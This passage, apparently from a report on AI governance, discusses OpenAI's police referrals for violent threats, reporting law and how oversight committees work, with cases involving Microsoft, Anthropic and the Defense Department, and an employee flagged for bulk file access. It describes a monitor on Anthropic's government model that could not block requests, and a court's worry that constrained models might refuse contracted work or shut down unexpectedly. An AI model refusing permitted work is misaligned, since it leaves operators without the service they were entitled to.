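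OpenAI says that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty. He must have been arrested around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from July to September. The second report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

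The Community Safety Report will cover July to December 2026, and a new edition will follow every six months. OpenAI has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of cases reviewed, the number referred in each country and what the police found. OpenAI should also count the cases in which reviewers cleared someone who later hurt people. Because the police often won't tell a company how a case ended, OpenAI should also publish the share of referrals with no known outcome.

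These figures are separate from police requests for data. Governments made 28 emergency requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026 and another 146 requests for the content of users' conversations or files. In those cases, the authorities were already interested in a particular person.

### The Florida case

The best-documented referral so far involves a 25-year-old Florida man. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, says that he began confiding in ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026. He described his former girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went. He soon wrote about raping and killing her, and said he would kill her by the end of the month.

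OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of his messages. By then he was also threatening the woman's family. A deputy who read the messages saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. When officers checked on the woman, she said he had kept contacting her through calls, texts and social media, using numbers generated by apps. She had saved screenshots of many threatening and abusive messages.

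The police arrested him that month. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated cyberstalking and written threats to kill, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. Under the plea deal he received eight years' probation, with no prison time and no felony conviction on his record. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he will also spend two years under electronic monitoring.

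This was an easier decision than the one in June 2025. The man had identified a real person and given a deadline, and the police could compare his messages with evidence that OpenAI had never seen. The woman's screenshots made the case much stronger than a chat log alone would have. The plea confirms that he threatened and stalked her, although it can't show whether he would have killed her.

Asia Business Daily places the threat in this case in March. If that is right, the deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the file. A referral through a national agency may be far too slow for an imminent threat, so the provider should also call the local police when it knows where the user or the target lives.

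The file also contained only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint. An officer who reads only the user's messages may not be able to tell whether the user was answering a question, continuing a story the chatbot had started or raising the subject unprompted. The replies would also show whether the chatbot had encouraged the user, which the provider may prefer not to reveal. The provider should send both sides of the relevant exchanges and any doubts its reviewers had.

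### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Providers have much less discretion over images of child sexual abuse, because US law requires them to report any they find, though not to search for them. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, compared with roughly two referrals a day for possible violence in the third quarter.

The duty is workable partly because the image itself is illegal, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict anything about the user. Matching against known images also settles many cases automatically, and the reports go to a clearinghouse set up to pass them to the right investigators. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and further support for those investigators.

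A paragraph about shooting up a school may be evidence of a crime, a short story or a cry for help, and no clearinghouse sorts reports of violent threats for the police as one does for child sexual abuse material. A law that fined companies for every threat they missed but never for a needless report would encourage them to report almost anything to the police.

Even for child abuse, the total number of reports doesn't show how many contained new material, identified an offender or led to a child's rescue.

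### Missed warnings and needless police visits

The strongest reason to refer more people is that a provider may be the only one who sees the warning signs. Someone planning an attack may hide it from family and friends but write about it to a chatbot for weeks. Giansante also argues that a company shouldn't set its own reporting standard when it faces no consequences for mistakes. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals must report some patients who pose a serious threat.

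But a bank's report normally goes to financial analysts, and a health professional has usually met the patient. A chatbot reviewer has no such analysts to report to and hasn't met the user. The report may send armed officers to the home of a crime writer, or of someone with unwanted violent thoughts they would never act on. OpenAI said that one of its reasons for not referring people too readily was the distress an unexpected police visit can cause. Such a visit can also be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis.

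Suppose a service has 500 million users, and one in a million is planning to kill someone. Of those 500 people, 400 write something alarming, but so do 50,000 other users.

| Test | Dangerous users referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer everyone who writes something alarming | 400 | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| Refer only those with further signs of danger | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |

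If the police spent two hours on each report, the broad test would keep about 50 officers busy for a year and send them to the wrong person more than 99% of the time. They would probably start to dismiss the reports, including the 400 about dangerous users. The narrow test would need little more than one officer, but it would miss 300 of the 500 dangerous users, compared with 100 under the broad test. Under the earlier illustrative figures, reporting a plan to kill was worthwhile if the chance that it was real exceeded 9%, and only the narrow test meets that threshold.

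The harm of a mistaken report depends heavily on how the police respond. A phone call or a visit with a mental health worker harms an innocent person much less than an armed raid, so weaker evidence would justify a report if the provider expected one of the milder responses. The provider can't choose the response, but it can influence the police by describing the evidence accurately. "The user wrote about a shooting, and we found no sign of a weapon or a date" should lead to a different response from "possible school shooter".

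Referrals may also make people stop confiding. A man who tells ChatGPT he wants to hurt his brother might be persuaded to call a helpline. If he expects a police report, he may say nothing or run a model on his own computer, and then nobody can calm him down or notice that he has become more dangerous. There is little evidence of how often this happens. The Florida man kept writing for two months, although OpenAI's practice of contacting the police was already public.

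In remarks quoted in The Daily Wire's *Criminal Investigation Targets ChatGPT*, Altman argued for an "AI privilege" that would keep conversations with a chatbot from the government, like those with a doctor or lawyer. This conflicts only partly with reporting users to the police, since a doctor's duty of confidentiality also has exceptions for serious threats. OpenAI has also said that it wants to encrypt messages on the user's device and detect dangers automatically, with only serious cases such as threats to life reaching a small team of reviewers. That would protect most users' privacy better, but it would also make referrals depend more on the automated system, because a reviewer who can't see the surrounding conversation may not recognise that a flagged message comes from a short story.

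A small review team can also delay decisions. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with disturbing material among millions of messages. When a threat is imminent, a correct decision may be useless if it comes a week late. A provider that widens its test for telling the police without hiring more reviewers could therefore miss more of the urgent cases.

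Some responses don't involve the police. OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would soon be able to end conversations with someone fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account if this kept happening. Since July, the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house and whether the threats are out of character, which a reviewer can't tell from a chat. But in some families the parent is the target or the cause of the distress, so reviewers should check for that before relying on an alert.

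An independent group could also review doubtful cases before they reach the police. Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Outside review would take some of the decision away from a company with a reputation to protect, and the experts would know which local services could help. But more people would see private conversations, so outside review makes most sense for the few cases in which the company's reviewers disagree.

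### What the law requires

When OpenAI reviewed the account in June 2025, no Canadian law clearly required it to tell the police. The government has since introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which law professor Geist describes as the government's third attempt at online harms legislation. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). It would also create a regulator that could impose large fines, according to Osman and Patriquin's *Online harms bill would give new regulator power to slap massive fines* (2026).

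A crisis protocol could mean showing the user a helpline number or calling the police, so the bill's effect will depend on details still to come. The Logic reported that the government had asked an expert panel whether companies should have to report imminent threats of violence, and that experts were concerned a low threshold for reporting could compromise privacy.

Scholars disagree about whether online harms law is the right way to regulate AI chatbots. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) called for ministers to bring chatbots under the law immediately. Geist (2026) argued against this a few weeks later in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, as ministers considered pressing companies to report more of what they found in private chats. The older online harms proposals were written mainly for social media, where the harm comes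 from material that other people can see. Private conversations raise different questions about surveillance.

British Columbia wanted more than C-34 offers, and in September its attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

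US federal law appears to place no general duty on AI companies to report threats of violence. The Stored Communications Act, which limits what communications services can disclose, allows but doesn't require them to give content to the authorities in an emergency if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

Courts may impose a duty to report before legislators do. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, arguing that the company should have called the police when it closed the account, according to The New York Times (2026). The plaintiffs in a separate federal lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University argue that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when the police may need to investigate a specific plan for imminent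 harm, PBS reports. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over that shooting, Schneider (2026) reported in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*. The man accused of the shooting has pleaded not guilty.

These cases weaken Giansante's point that companies face no consequences for staying silent. A company facing 37 lawsuits over one missed referral has a strong reason to refer the next user it is unsure about. An innocent person who gets a police visit, however, may never learn who sent the officers. If a court finds that OpenAI had a duty to report, it will have to say what evidence triggers that duty. Otherwise, providers may protect themselves by reporting far more people than the police can usefully investigate.

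## What an oversight committee does

An oversight committee is a standing group with authority to set, interpret and enforce a use policy. Reviewers can handle ordinary cases alone. The committee takes the cases they can't agree on and those where the customer is too important for a reviewer to suspend. OpenAI's staff had a disagreement of the first kind in June 2025, over whether to tell the police about a user.

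### Inside the user's organisation, inside the provider and outside both

The clearest written requirements are for organisations whose own staff use AI. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), gave the largest US federal agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The chair must be a deputy secretary or equivalent, usually the agency's second-highest official, and the vice-chair is its chief AI officer. The other members must cover IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

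The chair's rank matters because a deputy secretary can overrule a programme head who wants to keep a failing system. But the board's only task under the memorandum is to "coordinate and govern", and the specific powers belong to the agency and its chief AI officer. The agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the minimum safeguards, and only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Most of the rules therefore concern the agency's own use of AI, such as deciding who gets a benefit. An employee who abuses a chatbot would instead break the agency's policy on generative AI, which the memorandum required agencies to write within 270 days. None of these rules apply to AI in national security systems.

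Two general standards are less specific. Organisations that follow NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) should make senior leaders responsible for decisions about AI risk and settle in advance who can switch off a system that isn't working as intended. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard against which auditors can certify a company, requires top management to set an AI policy, review at planned intervals how well the arrangements work, and correct failures. A company could satisfy both with one responsible executive and no committee. ISO certification shows that a company has a procedure for making decisions, but not that the decisions are good.

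The best-known safety committees at AI providers deal more with new models than with users. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, gained the power in September 2024 to delay a launch over safety concerns, but that power doesn't help a reviewer who wants to suspend a large customer.

Meta's Oversight Board is a committee outside the company that began hearing cases in 2020. Users can appeal to it, and Meta can also refer cases. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but not its advice on general policy.

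The table shows how a committee of each kind could reasonably work.

| | Inside an organisation that uses AI | Inside a provider | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on it | The deputy head, the chief AI officer, and legal, security and privacy staff | The heads of policy, investigations, security and legal, with sales present but not voting | Independent experts, including some from affected groups |
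| What it decides | Which uses staff may make of AI, and hard cases about employees | Policy wording, exceptions, and sanctions on large customers | Disputed cases that the provider has already reviewed |
| What brings a case | A flag, a manager's report or a request for an exception | Reviewers who disagree, a staff complaint or a press report | An appeal by a user or a question from the provider |
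| Can it overrule the business? | Yes, if the chair outranks the department head | Only if its charter lets it suspend a customer without the sales team's consent | On single cases, if the provider has agreed to accept its rulings |

### From approving the policy to keeping the record

The committee begins by approving the policy. It should see the results of the two-reviewer test along with the proposed rule.

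The committee also oversees exceptions. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, and Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency's work. M-25-21 is a good model for recording such decisions. Before waiving a safeguard, the chief AI officer must explain in writing why applying it to that particular system would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days, and publish a summary unless the law prevents this. The yearly check is especially useful because an exception can otherwise stay in place after the reason for it no longer applies and the people who remember that reason have left.

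Of the committee's tasks, deciding hard cases takes the most time. A committee that meets for two hours every fortnight and spends 20 minutes on each case can hear 156 cases a year. Suppose the provider's reviewers decide 50,000 cases a year, and a second reviewer would disagree with 10% of the decisions. The committee could hear only about 3% of those 5,000 disputed cases, so it should choose cases that resemble many others and share its reasoning with the reviewers, who can apply it to the rest. It should also draw a few cases at random, because reviewers who choose every case can keep their own mistakes from the committee.

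Some cases can't wait two weeks, so one member should always be on duty with the power to impose a temporary measure. The measure lapses unless the committee confirms it within a few days.

Every quarter, the committee should review the error and appeal figures, including results from an audit of bans that nobody appealed. It helps to agree beforehand on what will trigger action. If the committee has decided that bans under a rule will stop whenever an audit finds more than 5% of them wrong, a manager can't explain away a result of 8%. Any order for a change should name the person responsible and a deadline. For example, the committee could tell the classifier team to raise a threshold within a week and report a month later on how much more abuse got through.

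The record of each decision should contain the rule, the evidence, the milder options the committee considered, the votes, and the names of any members who stepped aside. It should also describe what new evidence would reopen the case.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls. Several of the newspaper's sources said the calls came from broad or mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run the review, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

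Microsoft has a rule against mass surveillance, but it promises not to look at customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers therefore never opened the unit's files and worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in September that these records supported "elements of" The Guardian's account. They included evidence of how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, and of its use of AI services. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

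Microsoft then disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and told the ministry why. In his message, Smith attributes the decision to the company and mentions no committee. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The New Arab reported that the review had "determined" that Microsoft's products were helping with mass surveillance, which is stronger than Smith's wording. Storage records can show that a customer keeps an enormous amount of data and roughly where it is stored, but they can't show whose phone calls it contains.

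Microsoft's response was proportionate to that evidence, since it ended only the services that the records connected to the allegation. The weakness was that Microsoft already had the storage records but began the review that led to the cut-off only after a newspaper published the allegation. By then employees had been protesting against the company's involvement in the war, and about a dozen had lost their jobs or faced arrest, according to The New Arab. A committee could have set a trigger that didn't depend on content, such as a review whenever a military or intelligence customer's storage grows far beyond what its contract would suggest.

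The decision may not have ended the surveillance. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a report in The Guardian quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War, objected to the company's rules for customers. Nobody had accused the department of breaking them. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026.

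US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for defence work allowed several uses that its commercial policy restricted, including offensive hacking operations and some intelligence collection. The defence policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the defence department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

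Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to run autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

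Anthropic had even less information than Microsoft. It could not see the department's requests to Claude. Its limits on the department's use of Claude existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a journalist or a whistleblower.

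The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, denied that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions and said the limits concerned only broad areas of use. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, his worry was reasonable. A commander can't wait for a company's approval during an operation, so a provider should either agree in advance to an exception for a whole category of work or refuse it.

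Anthropic rejected the terms. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position on either use. Amodei later offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the department replaced them.

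The government's only explanation of the risk in the official record is Michael's four-page memorandum, dated 2 March, three days after the announcements. The record does not describe the milder measures the department had considered, although the law required it to find that none would be enough. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

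The San Francisco court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. It also found the designation arbitrary, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing work the contract allowed.

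This seems to contradict the San Francisco court, which treated it as undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. But a company that can't change a delivered model could still train new limits into the next one. The courts differed mainly over how far to trust the department's judgement of that risk. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new model before approving it. This should reduce the risk, although a test could miss a limit that takes effect only in unusual situations.

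On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

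In March, Amodei said the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. By September, Anthropic estimated that it had lost billions of dollars in business, Reuters reported. A committee inside Anthropic could have checked whether the two limits were worth the lost business and whether the offer on exceptions was workable, but it could not have made the department accept them.

### An employee who may be stealing data

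Most committees will deal with smaller cases. Suppose a building-supplies company gives its 2,000 employees an AI assistant that can read company files. The security team receives a flag about a finance analyst who normally opens about 30 files a day. Over several nights, the analyst had the assistant open 4,200 files, mostly supplier invoices, copy out the bank details and rank the suppliers by how much the company pays them.

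A thief planning to send fake invoices and an auditor looking for payments to suppliers that don't exist would both want this list.

The committee's duty member blocks exports and bulk searches from the analyst's account until Wednesday afternoon and preserves the logs. The analyst can still do ordinary work. If a day's block does 5 units of harm to an honest auditor and a theft would do 500, the block is justified when the chance of theft is above 5 / (5 + 500), or 1%. Dismissal needs much stronger evidence. Suppose it does 2,000 units of harm to an innocent person and would prevent only 100 more units of harm because exports are already blocked. The threshold is then 2,000 / (2,000 + 100), or 95%.

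The duty member then asks four questions:

| Question | Who or what can answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone authorise the work before it began? | The head of internal audit | Yes, in a letter dated 27 February, a week before the first session |
| Does the letter cover these files? | The letter, compared with the logs | It covers 3,900 of them, but the other 300 are staff pay records |
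| Where did the results go? | File and email logs | Only to a folder that belongs to the audit team |
| Why did the work happen at night? | The analyst, then the head of audit | The head of audit wanted to keep it from the rest of the department |

The duty member doesn't ask the analyst's manager, who may be the person under audit. For a similar reason, the finance director, who normally sits on the committee, takes no part. On Wednesday the other members issue this decision:

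"We find no misuse. The head of internal audit authorised a search for false suppliers before it began, and the results went only to the audit folder. The letter did not cover the 300 pay records, which the analyst opened because they were in the same folder as the invoices. We found no sign that anyone used them. We considered a warning but decided the mistake did not deserve one. The block ends today. The analyst will delete the copied pay records by Friday. From now on, the head of audit will register such searches with the security team before they start. We will reopen the case if any results appear outside the audit folder."

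With the register, the security team could confirm in minutes that the next audit is legitimate. Only one or two people should be able to read the register, since the people under audit could otherwise find out about the audit.

If the head of audit had written the letter on Tuesday afternoon, after the flag, the committee should have kept the block and brought in an outside investigator, because the head of audit might have been protecting the analyst or taking part in the theft.

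### Whether committees change outcomes

There is little good evidence that committees make better decisions than the staff they oversee. Reports on US agencies mainly show that an agency can have a committee, or a duty to set one up, without working controls. The Small Business Administration had an AI governance council running pilot projects while officials were still updating the agency's AI policies, according to FedScoop. The agency also failed to publish the required lists of its AI systems from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, MeriTalk reports. At the Agriculture Department, the inspector general found that officials had prioritized AI use over guardrails and lacked required controls, according to FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps*.

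Outsiders often can't check the results. The US tax agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office. The agency did not have to disclose 65 of them because they were too sensitive or were research projects.

Microsoft's review did lead to a different outcome, but it followed a newspaper investigation that provided new information, so the review process wasn't solely responsible. An outside board can also have influence through publicity rather than its formal powers. In 2022, Axon announced plans for drones armed with its Taser stun guns, although most of its AI ethics board had opposed even a limited trial. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

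A provider could test its own committee by sending some disputed cases to it and others, chosen at random, to an ordinary second reviewer. Auditors who didn't know which cases were which would then look for mistakes. Suppose they found that the committee was wrong in 12% of 200 cases and the second reviewer in 18% of another 200. The difference is 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 7 percentage points

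So the committee might be no better. With 600 cases in each group, the margin would fall to 4 points, but a committee that hears 156 cases a year would need almost four years to decide its 600. A provider could get an answer sooner by having the committee rejudge old cases, though the members might take more care when they knew it was a test.

### How committees fail

The simplest way for an oversight committee to fail is to have only the power to advise. Its members may spend a month on a case, only for the product team to ignore their advice. The charter should therefore list what the committee can stop without anyone's permission, such as a customer's access, a product feature or a faulty automatic ban. If the chief executive can overrule the committee, the charter should require written reasons that the board of directors will read.

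Money can distort a ruling even if nobody mentions it. On a provider's committee, the head of sales may have a bonus that depends on the customer being discussed, and every member with shares in the company has some interest in keeping a large account. Leaving the customer's name and revenue out of the case file helps with ordinary customers, but members would recognise a defence ministry even without its name. For cases like that, the committee needs a few members from outside the company whom the executives can't remove. Hiring a law firm, as Microsoft did, brings in people with no stake in the sale, but the company still chooses the firm, pays it and decides what to publish.

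The harm from slow rulings is harder to see. If a committee meets once a month and requests arrive evenly, an employee waits 15 days on average before anyone looks at a request, and another month if the committee has a question. Someone with a report due on Friday will probably paste the data into a personal chatbot account instead. The organisation then has no logs, no contract covering the data and no way to notice a leak. A committee that takes six weeks to approve a safe tool may therefore cause more risk than one that approves a slightly flawed tool in two days.

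M-25-21 tries to prevent such delays by telling agencies to let trained officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level. It also exempts small, short pilots from the full safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. A company could similarly let one committee member approve low-risk requests within two days, for 90 days at a time, and have the full committee check a sample later. The committee should also count how often staff use unapproved tools, where the company's network records show it. If that number rises after the committee refuses a request, staff may be taking the same risk with tools the committee can't monitor.
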